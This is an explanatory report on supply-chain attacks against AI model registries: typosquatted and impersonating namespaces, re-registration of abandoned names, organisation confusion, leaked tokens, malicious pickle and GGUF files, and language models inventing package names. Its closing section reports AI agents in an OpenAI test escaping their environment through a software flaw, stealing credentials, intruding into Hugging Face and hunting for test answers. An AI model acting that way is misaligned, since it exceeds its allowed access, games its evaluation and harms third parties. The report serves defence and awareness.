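# Typosquatting and supply-chain attacks on public AI model registries

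## How does a model's name lead to files and code on a user's machine?

A model registry is a public site that stores AI models and serves them to people and programs by name. Typosquatting here means registering a name similar to a trusted one so that a person or program fetches the wrong model. It is a kind of software supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants something harmful in a component the victim brings in from outside, rather than attacking the victim's systems directly. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) warn in *ConfuGuard* that, for both software packages and AI models, anyone who can get an engineer to install a malicious package may gain access to the resources of everyone downstream.

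Training a large model is expensive, so most developers adapt one that somebody else has trained. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 practitioners who did this through Hugging Face, the largest registry. The practitioners commonly picked models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they expected those companies to have cleaned their training data carefully. On a registry, users judge a publisher largely by reading a name.

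### The registries

Hugging Face is a company whose site, the Hub, hosts models, datasets and small applications. Each model has a repository, which is a folder of its files with the full history of changes to them. The security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned every public model repository on the Hub on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389. The 2023 interview study used a dataset of 63,182, so the number has grown more than fiftyfold since then. It has roughly tripled since January 2025, when the ConfuGuard team put it at 1.1 million. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, put the Hub's audience at more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies.

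Developers also get models from other registries. Alibaba runs ModelScope, which many Chinese developers use. Google's Kaggle offers models alongside datasets and programming notebooks. Ollama serves models that people run on their own computers. Customers of the large cloud companies can deploy a model in a few steps from catalogues such as Google's Vertex AI Model Garden and the one in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

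These sites copy models from one another. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry and Kaggle all offered many models that came from Hugging Face. Their customers can therefore run a Hugging Face model without visiting Hugging Face, and are exposed to any problems it has. Removing a model from Hugging Face does not remove the copies. On 29 November 2026, the German site KIberblick checked the five malicious repositories that Düzgün's scan had found, and reported the results in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had disabled all five, but Ollama still served one of the files, with the same SHA-256 hash, from a page that showed 173 downloads.

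### Names and who may register them

On PyPI, the main registry for Python code, a package has a one-part name such as `requests`. Only one package can hold that name, and the name doesn't show who published it. A Hugging Face model name has two parts, as in `google-bert/bert-base-uncased`. The part before the slash is the namespace, the account of the person or organisation that published the model, and the part after it is the model's own name.

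Nobody else can open an account called `google-bert` while that account exists, but any account holder can publish a model called `bert-base-uncased` under their own namespace. Many people do something similar for honest reasons, since developers constantly adapt, convert and republish each other's models. A familiar model name after the slash is therefore weak evidence of where the model came from, and users have to rely mostly on the namespace. Jiang and colleagues point out that a two-level name also gives an attacker more to imitate than a single-level one.

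The same team examined six registries, including Hugging Face and PyPI, and found almost no constraints on registering a name. Each registry defines a set of allowed characters and forbids duplicates, but otherwise names go to whoever registers them first. An applicant for a new namespace does not have to show any connection to the company or project that the name suggests.

Once an account exists, control over its models is tighter. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, only the owner can upload to a personal repository, while in an organisation each member's rights determine whether they can upload. An owner can move a model into an organisation where they have write access, and an administrator can move one out, but users cannot transfer models directly to each other. These rules protect a name only while someone owns it. Unit 42, which reported its findings to Google in February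 2025, found that when a user or organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the namespace again.

### What a repository holds

Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* describes the Hub as a collection of Git repositories. Git is the version-control system that most programmers use to track changes to their files. Each saved set of changes is called a commit. Each commit has a commit hash, which is computed from the repository's contents and history and identifies one exact version. On the Hub, the hash is a string of 40 hexadecimal characters.

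A typical model repository contains the weights, which are the numbers that training produced and by far the largest files. A configuration file records the architecture, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and a model card written by the uploader describes the model. Some repositories also hold Python files, which the model needs if standard software doesn't already support its architecture. Jiang and colleagues, in the interview study, find that a model repository has everything an ordinary software package has, plus the weights and other machine-learning parts. The weights make a repository harder to review, because a programmer may notice something odd when reading source code but can't check several billion numbers by reading them.

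The weights come in one of several formats, and the format affects what can happen when a program opens the file.

Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects to disk, and PyTorch, a leading machine-learning library, traditionally stores weights in it. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows how those instructions can import and call Python functions. Python's documentation warns that the format is not secure, because a malicious file can run any code while a program is opening it.

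Hugging Face designed the Safetensors format as a replacement. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file with a short header in JSON, a plain-text data format, followed by raw numerical data, with nothing to execute. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned an outside security audit of the format in 2023. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

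GGUF stores a whole model in a single file for local use with programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. The file contains a header, a table of metadata, an index of the weights, and the weights themselves, in that order. The metadata can include a chat template, a small program that turns each conversation into the exact text that the model receives. A GGUF file can therefore contain code, though Düzgün notes that the template usually runs inside a restricted engine with no access to Python.

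A publisher may also attach a signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a specific key approved the files. Hugging Face lets users sign their commits, but notes that a signed commit shows where a file came from, not whether it is safe. The ordinary loading call does not check for a signature.

### One loading call, step by step

Developers usually fetch a model through a software library, and Transformers, which Hugging Face maintains, is a common choice. Hugging Face's *Loading models* gives this as the standard call:

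`AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf")`

Everything the developer specifies about the model's origin is in the quoted name. The library does the rest.

The text in quotation marks can be either the path to a folder on the user's disk or the name of a model on the Hub. Often nobody types it when the model is loaded. It may come from an old script or the default settings of an open-source tool.

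The library requests the repository with that name from the Hub. If the model has moved to another account, the Hub redirects the request to the new location, and the call succeeds without any change to the user's code. If the name has neither a repository nor a redirect, the call fails with a 404 error.

A repository may hold hundreds of versions. The call's optional `revision` setting selects one by branch (a named line of development), tag (a label on one version) or commit hash. According to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, the default is `main`, the principal branch, and Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* confirms that this means the latest version on that branch. The same line of code can therefore fetch different files from one day to the next. In one of the two campaigns that Düzgün found, the uploader published two models and later made them dangerous by rewriting their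 chat templates, without changing the models' names. Setting `revision` to a commit hash fixes the version, which is called pinning.

The library downloads the model's configuration and weights. It takes the weights in safetensors format if the repository has them, but the uploader decides which formats to offer and may upload the weights only as pickle.

The library caches the files it downloads so that later calls don't have to download several gigabytes again. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes a layout in which each repository gets a folder named after the model, with the slash replaced by two hyphens. Inside it, a small text file records the commit hash that `main` last pointed to. The library stores the contents in files named by their SHA-1 or SHA-256 hash, and each commit has a "snapshot" folder of links to its files. Several programs share this cache, including llama.cpp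 and the model server vLLM, so each can use files that another downloaded. Cached files remain on the machine after the registry removes the originals.

The library reads the model type from the configuration file, or tries to infer it from the model's name if the type is missing, and picks the matching code from its own collection. It then builds an empty model of the right shape and fills in the downloaded weights. If a model needs code that the library does not have, the user must set the `trust_remote_code` option to true, which lets Python files from the repository run on the user's machine. The option is off by default, and Hugging Face advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read.

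| Step | What the software checks | What the user takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Whether it is a local folder or a model on the Hub | That this is the name the user meant |
| Lookup | That a repository, or a redirect to one, exists | That the account behind the name is the publisher the user has in mind |
| Version | That the branch, tag or commit exists | That the publisher made the latest changes and meant well by them |
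| Download | Which weight formats the repository offers | That the registry is sending what the publisher uploaded, and that its scanners missed nothing |
| Cache | Whether a file for that commit is already on disk | That nobody has changed the stored copy |
| Loading | That the library has code for this type of model, or that the user has allowed outside code | That the files do nothing harmful on opening, and that the model behaves as its card describes |

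Nearly every entry in the middle column concerns whether something exists, and none concerns who made it. The hashes in the cache don't identify the maker either. The Hub supplies them together with the files, so at best they show that the user's copy matches the Hub's copy. The documented procedure for finding a cached file uses whatever file is in the expected place, without recomputing the hashes. The cache folder is named after the model and records nothing about the account that held that name at the time.

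Hugging Face scans every file that users upload, but warns that the scanning is not foolproof. The `trust_remote_code` option stops outside Python files from running unnoticed, but it covers only those files, not code inside a pickle file. It also leaves the decision whether to run them to a user who may know nothing about the repository beyond its name.

### Three ways for the name to fail

The user may request the wrong name. In May 2026, for example, a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). In this case, the registry works as designed and delivers what the user requested. The user makes the mistake before the lookup, while reading, typing or searching, and carefully comparing the requested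 name with the publisher's real name would reveal it.

A correctly spelled name can also lead to the wrong owner. If a publisher deletes its account, a stranger can register the same account name, and code that still uses the publisher's original model name can then load the stranger's files. Comparing spellings doesn't catch this because the name is unchanged, and the loading call doesn't check who owns the account. Unit 42 demonstrated the attack by taking over abandoned namespaces that Google's and Microsoft's catalogues still listed, then running its own code on the machines that deployed the models.

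In the third case, the name and the owner are both right, but somebody else has altered the files. An intruder might steal a publisher's password and upload a new version, which every unpinned call would then fetch as the latest. The intruder could also break into the registry itself. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in the year. Knowing who owns the account does not protect the user from either attack. The user would need a way to check that the files match the ones the publisher approved, and that check would have to rely on something the intruder does not control.

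## How do near-identical names mislead people and programs?

To exploit a mistaken request, an attacker has to predict which wrong name people or programs will request and register it before anyone else does. Attackers have done this on software registries since at least 2016, according to the developer Nesbitt, who keeps a dataset of 143 confirmed cases. Most of the research concerns software packages, but much of it also applies to models.

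Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Typosquatting*, gathered 1,232 documented attacks on PyPI, npm (a registry for JavaScript) and RubyGems (one for Ruby). They sorted the deceptive names by hand into 13 categories, 12 of which involve imitating a particular package. Jiang and colleagues later added four patterns in ConfuGuard, two of which suit the two-part names of model registries. Those two come last here, after Neupane and colleagues' twelve:

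| Change | Genuine name | Deceptive name | Victim's likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character added, dropped, replaced or swapped | `express` | `experss` | Mistypes the name |
| Look-alike character | `jellyfish` | `jeilyfish` | Misreads it |
| Similar sound | `uglify-js` | `uglyfi.js` | Misspells it |
| Regional spelling | `colorama` | `colourama` | Uses the spelling of another country |
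| Different separator | `active-support` | `activesupport` | Forgets the punctuation |
| Different grammatical form | `serialize` | `serializes` | Misremembers the ending |
| Reordered words | `python-nmap` | `nmap-python` | Misremembers the order |
| Part left out | `pwdhash` | `pwd` | Remembers only part of the name |
| Part added | `dateutil` | `python3-dateutil` | Takes it for a version of the original |
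| Namespace merged into the name | `@cicada/render` | `cicada-render` | Forgets that the name has two parts |
| Word of similar meaning | `bz2file` | `bzip` | Remembers the meaning but not the word |
| Familiar word of different meaning | `discord.js` | `discord.app` | Takes it for a related product |
| Impersonation squatting | `meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf` | `facebook-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf` | Takes the account for the publisher's |
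| Compound squatting | `@typescript_eslint/eslint_plugin` | `@typescript_eslinter/eslint` | Recognises the parts without comparing them |

Neupane and colleagues' remaining category covers names that contain a well-known brand without imitating any one package, such as `plutov-slack-client`.

Look-alike characters can fool someone who checks the name. Nesbitt notes that a small *l*, the digit 1 and a capital *I* look almost the same in many fonts. The security tester 5stars217, in *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, found the same problem on Hugging Face's site, where the font makes 1 and *l* look much alike. A user can check such a name on the site, copy it exactly, and still get the wrong model.

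An impersonation squatter copies the model's name exactly and changes only the namespace. In compound squatting, the attacker changes both. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a separate pattern because the combined changes make ordinary spelling comparisons harder.

Typosquatting is a common name for all of these tricks, but Neupane and colleagues dispute its implication that the victims mistyped something. They assign 82% of their attacks to the first eleven categories on their list, which they regard as broadly semantic, and use the one-character change category only for names that fit nowhere else. One campaign on RubyGems supplied 722 of the 1,232 attacks, all of them made by changing separators, and without it the share falls to 43%. The lower figure is the better guide, but it may still overestimate the share that typing errors can't explain, because `colourama` and `serializes` count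 as semantic although each is one keystroke away from the original. The researchers also classified only names, so they don't know how any particular person came to install a package.

Nesbitt cites an analysis of 40 past attacks on PyPI in which 18 of the names were within two edits of their targets and the other 22 were further off. In *Bewear Python Typosquatting Is About More Than Typos*, IQT examined PyPI attacks from 2017 to 2020 and concluded that they caught both people who misspelled a name and people who were confused about which package they wanted.

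### Counting edits

Edit distance is a common measure of how similar two names are. It is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other.

Take `meta-llama`, the namespace where Meta publishes its Llama models. An error message from Hugging Face's software, which Red Hat reproduces on its support site, sets out the rules for names. They may contain alphanumeric characters, hyphens, underscores and full stops. Two hyphens or two full stops may not stand together, and neither character may begin or end a name. Ignoring case, and taking "alphanumeric" to mean the 26 unaccented letters and ten digits, the alphabet has 39 characters. The number of names exactly one edit from `meta-llama` is then as follows:

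| Edit | Possibilities | Duplicates | Against the rules | Distinct valid names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a character | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Replace a character | 10 × 38 = 380 | 0 | 6 | 374 |
| Insert a character | 11 × 39 = 429 | 10 | 5 | 414 |
| Total | 819 | 11 | 11 | 797 |

The duplicate deletion comes from the double *l*, since removing either one gives `meta-lama`. Duplicate insertions arise because adding an *m* before or after the first *m* gives the same name, and the same is true for each of the ten characters. If account names can contain only letters, digits and hyphens, the total falls from 797 to 759.

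Swapping two neighbouring letters, which Nesbitt thinks is probably the most common typing error, counts as two edits under this definition. Such swaps in `meta-llama` add eight names, including `metal-lama`, to the 797. Replacing any two characters gives 64,980 names, before the rules exclude any. Meta could register a few of the most likely misspellings in advance, but not all of them.

Three deceptive Hugging Face namespaces vary widely in their edit distance from the names they resemble. `EleuterAI` is one edit from `EleutherAI`, missing only the *h*. `Open-OSS` is four edits from `openai`, since changing `-oss` to `ai` takes two substitutions and two deletions. `facebook-llama` is seven edits from `meta-llama`, since changing `facebook` to `meta` takes three substitutions and four deletions.

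Seven edits is a lot for names this short, since it is enough to turn any name of up to seven characters into any other such name, for instance `google` into `nvidia`. The name `facebook-llama` hardly resembles Meta's account name in spelling, but it is convincing because Meta used to be called Facebook.

A user could reach `EleuterAI` by mistyping `EleutherAI`, but would choose `facebook-llama` only if they believed the account was Meta's. Typing more carefully doesn't prevent that second mistake.

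### Where the wrong name comes from

Many people mistype package names. For a bachelor's thesis in 2016, Nikolai Tschacher uploaded packages with slightly misspelled names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems. Nesbitt reports that they reached more than 17,000 machines, and that half of these ran the code with administrator rights. Another developer registered the Ruby package `bundle` in 2011 to help people who meant to install `bundler`. It only installs `bundler`, and has 8 million downloads.

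Model names probably leave less room for typing errors. `meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf` has 29 characters, and most people will copy a name that long instead of typing it. If the source they copy from has the wrong name, their copy will be wrong too.

People may copy a wrong name from a tutorial or somebody else's configuration file. Nesbitt describes a study of GitHub, a code-sharing site where names, like those on model registries, put the owner before a slash. The security company Orca registered organisations such as `actons` and `circelci`, whose names resemble those of the owners of popular automation scripts. It also found 158 repositories that already referred to a malicious organisation called `action`. Once a wrong name is in a file, the software requests it at every run, and anyone who copies the file also gets the wrong name.

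Search results can mislead too. In the Hugging Face forum thread *How do we report & take down an organization impersonating our org?*, davidxmle wrote that a former employee had registered the company's name. The company had to add `-io` to its own account name, and a search for the company showed the former employee's organisation first. Because the impostor had the exact name, anyone who judged by spelling would have picked the wrong account. Trending lists can mislead people who haven't searched for anything. `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, according to a HiddenLayer advisory quoted by longform.social.

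A program can also load the wrong model without anyone misspelling or misreading a name. Since a loading call also accepts local folders, a script may use `models/summariser` to refer to a folder on the user's disk. If the folder is missing, the library may request a model of that name from the Hub instead. The owner of an account called `models` could then control what the script receives. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes this attack as a descendant of dependency confusion, in which a package manager fetches a public package because it has the same name as a company's internal one.

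### Names that language models invent

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers the invented name, anyone who then follows the same advice installs the attacker's package. Researchers call the invented package a package hallucination and the attack slopsquatting.

Willison (2024) describes an early demonstration by Bar Lanyado, who asked several language models 2,500 programming questions. One package they repeatedly invented was `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

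The most recent measurement, Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), repeats a study of 2024's models with five newer ones: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In April 2026 each model answered almost 40,000 programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript, giving 199,840 answers in total. Churilov extracted the package names from the install commands and import statements and, in November, looked them up on PyPI and npm, checking each name with two independent methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if every check found nothing, or if somebody had created the package only after the model mentioned it.

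Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were of invented packages, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one. In the 2024 study, the commercial models averaged 5.2% and the open ones 21.7%. The commercial models have therefore improved little, while DeepSeek, the one open model in the new group, now performs about as well as they do. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, mainly because they counted some correct import statements as inventions when a Python package's import name differed from its install name.

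An attacker needs names that models invent repeatedly. All five models invented the same 104 names, so registering one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Models also invent the same names for skills, which are add-ons that an AI agent can install. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found 219 invented skill names that at least two models had produced. One of them, `classification-model-builder`, came from six models.

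Few of these invented names look like typing errors. Raconteur's *Three minute explainer slopsquatting* reports that in the 2024 study only 13% were typos, while 38% were structured like a real name. Churilov found that 54 of the 104 shared names were one edit from a registered package, but a plausible name is likely to be close to a registered one by chance, since npm and PyPI together hold about five million names. Allowing two edits raises the count to 81, which is why Churilov considers that measure almost meaningless.

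Attackers have so far made little use of invented names. Of 2,282 such names, somebody registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. Somebody registered only one of its 104 names, about the same rate as for the unpublished names, though the comparison was so small that it could have detected only a large effect. Old names may be a more immediate danger. The models' output included at least 23 packages that had once hosted malware and that the registries had since removed.

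Churilov measured software packages, not AI models, and did not test assistants that can search the web. The closest evidence on names written as owner/name comes from GitHub. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six language models for the command to download each of 15 repositories, giving the repository's name but not its owner. They asked each model 100 times per repository. The models got the owner wrong in 0.9% of answers about five famous repositories created between 2013 and 2018, and in 92.4% of answers about ten popular ones from 2025. Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since most of the recent repositories appeared after the models' training data ended. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, the owner the model named did not exist, so anyone could have registered it.

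Web search removed most of these errors. The coding assistant Cursor CLI got the right repository 93.4% of the time when it searched before downloading, but was wrong 99.1% of the time when it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address. Whether it searched depended on the language model behind it and the wording of the request.

Language models may well make the same mistake with names on Hugging Face. A new model's name often spreads quickly through news and discussion, but an assistant trained before the release has to guess the namespace. Neither Churilov nor Spira and colleagues measured how often this happens.

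### Organisation confusion

A false namespace can also attract people who want to upload models. 5stars217, who has used the technique in authorised security tests, calls it organisation confusion and rates it the most effective way to expose people to a malicious model.

An outsider creates an organisation on Hugging Face in a company's name and enters the email addresses of the company's employees. Hugging Face then sends the invitations, so they look official. When 5stars217 did this, other employees found the organisation on their own and asked to join. 5stars217 admitted them and gave them permission to upload, and some created repositories there.

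The outsider, who controls the organisation, can read and change everything the employees upload. A colleague who later loads one of those models may know and have good reason to trust the person who made it. Only the organisation's ownership is false, since the company's name is spelled correctly, the invitation really came from Hugging Face, and the model really is a colleague's work.

5stars217 proposed that invitations should come from the sender's own email address, and that anyone founding an organisation should be required to have an email address at the matching domain. Hugging Face does not appear to have adopted the second proposal. Its *Managing organizations* page directs users to a form for creating an organisation and explains how to send email invitations in bulk and accept requests to join. In May 2026 Hugging Face still offered all of this and mentioned no need for a matching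 address. *HuggingFace API users*, a community page on Hugging Face from June 2026, still had a button for asking to join.

Hugging Face's email-domain controls protect the genuine organisation but don't stop employees from joining a false one. An administrator can enter the company's domain so that anyone with a matching address may join. One of the administrator's own addresses must also match, according to the setting's wording as quoted in a user's forum post, *Access control for organization with verified name*. An outsider who creates a false organisation therefore can't claim the company's domain, but can leave the setting blank and invite employees by email. On paid plans, Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* adds an option to approve each new member with a matching address, which keeps unwanted people out of the real organisation.

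The steps that 5stars217 described therefore still seemed possible in mid-2026. Finding out how many employees would accept such an invitation today would take a new test with a company's consent.

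## How can an attacker take over a name that was genuine?

An attacker can register an account name that the publisher has given up. Unit 42, which published research on this attack in September 2025, calls it model namespace reuse and explains it with an invented company, DentalAI. In the example, DentalAI publishes `DentalAI/toothfAIry`, a model that finds cavities in dental images, and developers build the model's name into diagnostic tools and medical platforms.

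DentalAI later deletes its Hugging Face account. An attacker then registers the name and uploads harmful files as a new `toothfAIry`. The attacker doesn't need DentalAI's password, and doesn't have to lure anyone to a new page because other people's code already refers to `DentalAI/toothfAIry`.

### Deletion and transfer

Between the deletion and the new registration, requests for the model fail with a 404 error, which gives developers a chance to notice that the model is gone and choose another. Programs that nobody runs or maintains during that time keep the old name, and they start working again once the attacker uploads a replacement.

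When a model is transferred to another account, its users get no warning that the old name could be taken over. Suppose a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI and moves its models to its own account. The Hub now answers requests for the old name with a 307 code, which redirects the program to `Dentalligence/toothfAIry`. DentalAI's administrators delete their old account, and everyone's software still works. If an attacker registers `DentalAI` and uploads a model under the old name, the Hub serves that model instead of redirecting.

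| Stage | DentalAI deletes its models with its account | DentalAI transfers its models first |
|---|---|---|
| DentalAI's account is still open | DentalAI's model loads | The redirect leads to Dentalligence's model |
| DentalAI has closed its account | The call fails with a 404 error | The redirect still leads to Dentalligence's model |
| An attacker has registered the name and uploaded a model | The attacker's model loads | The attacker's model loads |

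Hugging Face's redirects used to be less reliable. One user pieced together their history in *How to change your username*, a Hugging Face forum thread from July 2026. In 2021, Hugging Face's staff moved an organisation's models to a new name and warned that they could not redirect the old one. In 2022, somebody found that an old name worked in a web browser but not in the `from_pretrained` call, and Hugging Face merged a fix for a related fault that August. Better redirects have kept many programs from breaking, but they have also removed the error that would have prompted developers to update the name.

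### The 2023 warning

The security company Legit Security had described the same weakness in October 2023 and called it AIJacking. Its article *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted by the Hugging Face* begins with a test on one of the company's own accounts. The researchers renamed the account, saw the Hub redirect requests to the new name, and found that anyone could claim the old one. Renaming an account can therefore free its old name, just as deleting the account can.

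The researchers then looked for real cases. Hugging Face has no public archive of past names, so they collected old lists of its models from the Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages. They requested each model and kept those that redirected from an account name nobody held any more. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, since the Wayback Machine had saved only some of the pages.

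Legit Security took over one of the free names, `sberbank-ai`, which its owner had changed to `ai-forever`. The models in that namespace had more than 250,000 downloads in total. The number of people at risk was probably much smaller, because one user can account for many downloads and only programs that still used the old name would have fetched the researchers' files.

Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism to protect popular names. According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, the mechanism automatically retired the old names of the most popular models and datasets, and staff retired others by hand. It had missed `sberbank-ai`, which Hugging Face added to its blocklist only after the report. Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, doubted that manual retirement could keep up. Hugging Face also advised users to pin a specific version, so that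 the download would fail if someone else had taken over the name.

### Tests on cloud catalogues

Sixteen months after Legit Security's warning, Unit 42 told Google that the company's model catalogue, the Vertex AI Model Garden, had the same weakness. A green check mark next to a Hugging Face model meant that Google had verified that the model could run on Vertex AI, but customers could easily have mistaken it for a check on the publisher. Unit 42 found several models that still had the mark although their authors had deleted their accounts.

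The researchers uploaded a model under one of these names and included code in it that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider send commands to the machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the dedicated container running it, a partly isolated environment with limited scope inside Google Cloud. The test did not give them control of Google's wider systems or of everything in a customer's account.

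The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers obtained the permissions of the deployed model's endpoint, which Unit 42 describes as a first foothold in the user's Azure environment. An attacker's further access would depend on how broad the customer had made those permissions. The researchers removed the harmful code from both models after the tests.

Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose author has disappeared from Hugging Face. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers can no longer deploy them. This deals with the listings that Unit 42 exploited, but a daily scan may not detect a closed account for several hours. If the scan checks only whether the account exists, it would also miss a name that an attacker re-registered in that time. Unit 42 describes no similar change at Microsoft, and warned that anyone who fetched models by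 name alone was still at risk.

Several of the Hugging Face models on Kaggle also had names that a stranger could register, so an attacker's version could have spread to Kaggle too, although Unit 42 did not demonstrate a takeover through Kaggle.

### References in open-source projects

Unit 42 also searched GitHub for code that loads models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked whether their owners' accounts still existed. Thousands of projects, including some well-known ones and some that belonged to prominent organisations, referred to names that anyone could register. Some of the models had disappeared, so the code that loaded them no longer worked. Others had moved to new owners, and redirects from the old names kept the projects running normally.

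In one popular project, a reusable name was the default setting for a command-line option, so anyone who ran the program without choosing a model would have requested that one, probably without seeing its name. The researchers found more reusable names in model cards, documentation and example notebooks, from which other developers copy code. They did not measure how many people ran any of this code, so the thousands of projects show how common the stale references are, but not how many machines an attacker could reach.

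### Hugging Face's rule on old names

Hugging Face does not appear to have published a rule on when others can claim a deleted or renamed namespace. A March 2025 version of its *Repository Settings* covers who may rename or transfer a repository, but not what happens to the account name left behind.

*How to change your username* reports that by July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation promised to redirect the old address of a single renamed or transferred repository to the new one. It found no such promise for an organisation that changes its whole namespace, and could not establish whether Hugging Face reserves the old name, or for how long. Somebody had asked on the forum in June whether redirects would work after an organisation changed its name, but had received no official answer.

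GitHub, by contrast, publishes part of its policy, including a rule for container images, which are packaged programs ready to run. Its *Username reference* says that when an owner renames an account, GitHub permanently retires the full former name of any public image with more than 5,000 downloads. Less popular images don't get this protection.

A publisher that moves its models elsewhere can keep its old account open to avoid relying on an unpublished rule. This is little help to users, who can't make a publisher keep an account and may not know that it has closed.

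### Leaked access tokens

An attacker with the right credentials can take over a name while its publisher still has the account. Programs can use an access token, a secret string of characters, to prove to the Hub which account they are acting for. Anyone who holds a token with write access can change that account's models. Developers sometimes publish code with their tokens still in it.

Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, searched GitHub and Hugging Face for exposed Hugging Face API tokens in November 2023 and found 1,681 that still worked. They gave access to accounts at 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. The tokens included 655 with write access, 77 of which could write to an organisation's repositories.

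The exposed organisations included Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI, which publish the well-known Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia families of language models, respectively. To demonstrate the exposure, Lanyado created an empty repository called `test` in the genuine `meta-llama` namespace. He could also have altered the existing models, which had millions of downloads.

Lanyado told the affected users and organisations, and many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the same day. He had also found that an old type of organisation token could still read private models, although Hugging Face had officially withdrawn it. The company closed that loophole. Developers could still publish new tokens by accident, so Lanyado urged Hugging Face to search continuously for exposed tokens and revoke them, as GitHub already did with some of its own.

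### The conversion bot

In February 2024, HiddenLayer found a way to misuse SFconvertbot, an account that publishers had good reason to trust. The bot was part of a Hugging Face service that converted pickle weights into the safer Safetensors format. Anyone could ask the service to convert any public model, and the bot would then send the model's owner a pull request, which is a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

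The service had to open a pickle file to convert it, which risked running any code inside. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how researchers ran their own code inside the service by submitting a specially made model. The researchers showed that they could send data out of the environment that held the bot's access token, but they did not take the token. An attacker with the token could have sent pull requests in the bot's name to any repository on the site.

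HiddenLayer also built an imitation of the service and changed the imitation's code in a way that persisted after a page reload. On the real service, a similar change might have let an attacker tamper with every model that people submitted afterwards. If someone converted a private model, the attacker might have stolen that person's own token as well.

Owners still had to accept the bot's pull requests, but many did so readily. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, including some that Google and Microsoft had accepted. One Google image model had been downloaded 3.8 million times in the previous month, and the bot's pull request was the only one Google had accepted for it.

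HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with that Google model and reported no real attacks through the bot. It warned Hugging Face before publishing so the company could close the service or add safeguards, but its article does not mention a fix.

### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face itself. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous agent system used a malicious dataset to get into the servers that process datasets, then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

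The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. The agents had to exploit a program and retrieve a hidden answer, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in it and used it to get online, then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

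Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

Leaked tokens helped the agents get in. On 10 July, more than two years after Lanyado's advice, one agent found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, confirmed that they had write access and shared them with the other agents.

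Over the next three days, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They gained full control of at least one machine and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed.

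The agents also changed a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and opened a draft pull request. Somebody closed the request, and the change never reached the software that Hugging Face runs or distributes. If it had, the agents might have affected people who had never downloaded anything from the 14 exposed accounts.

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

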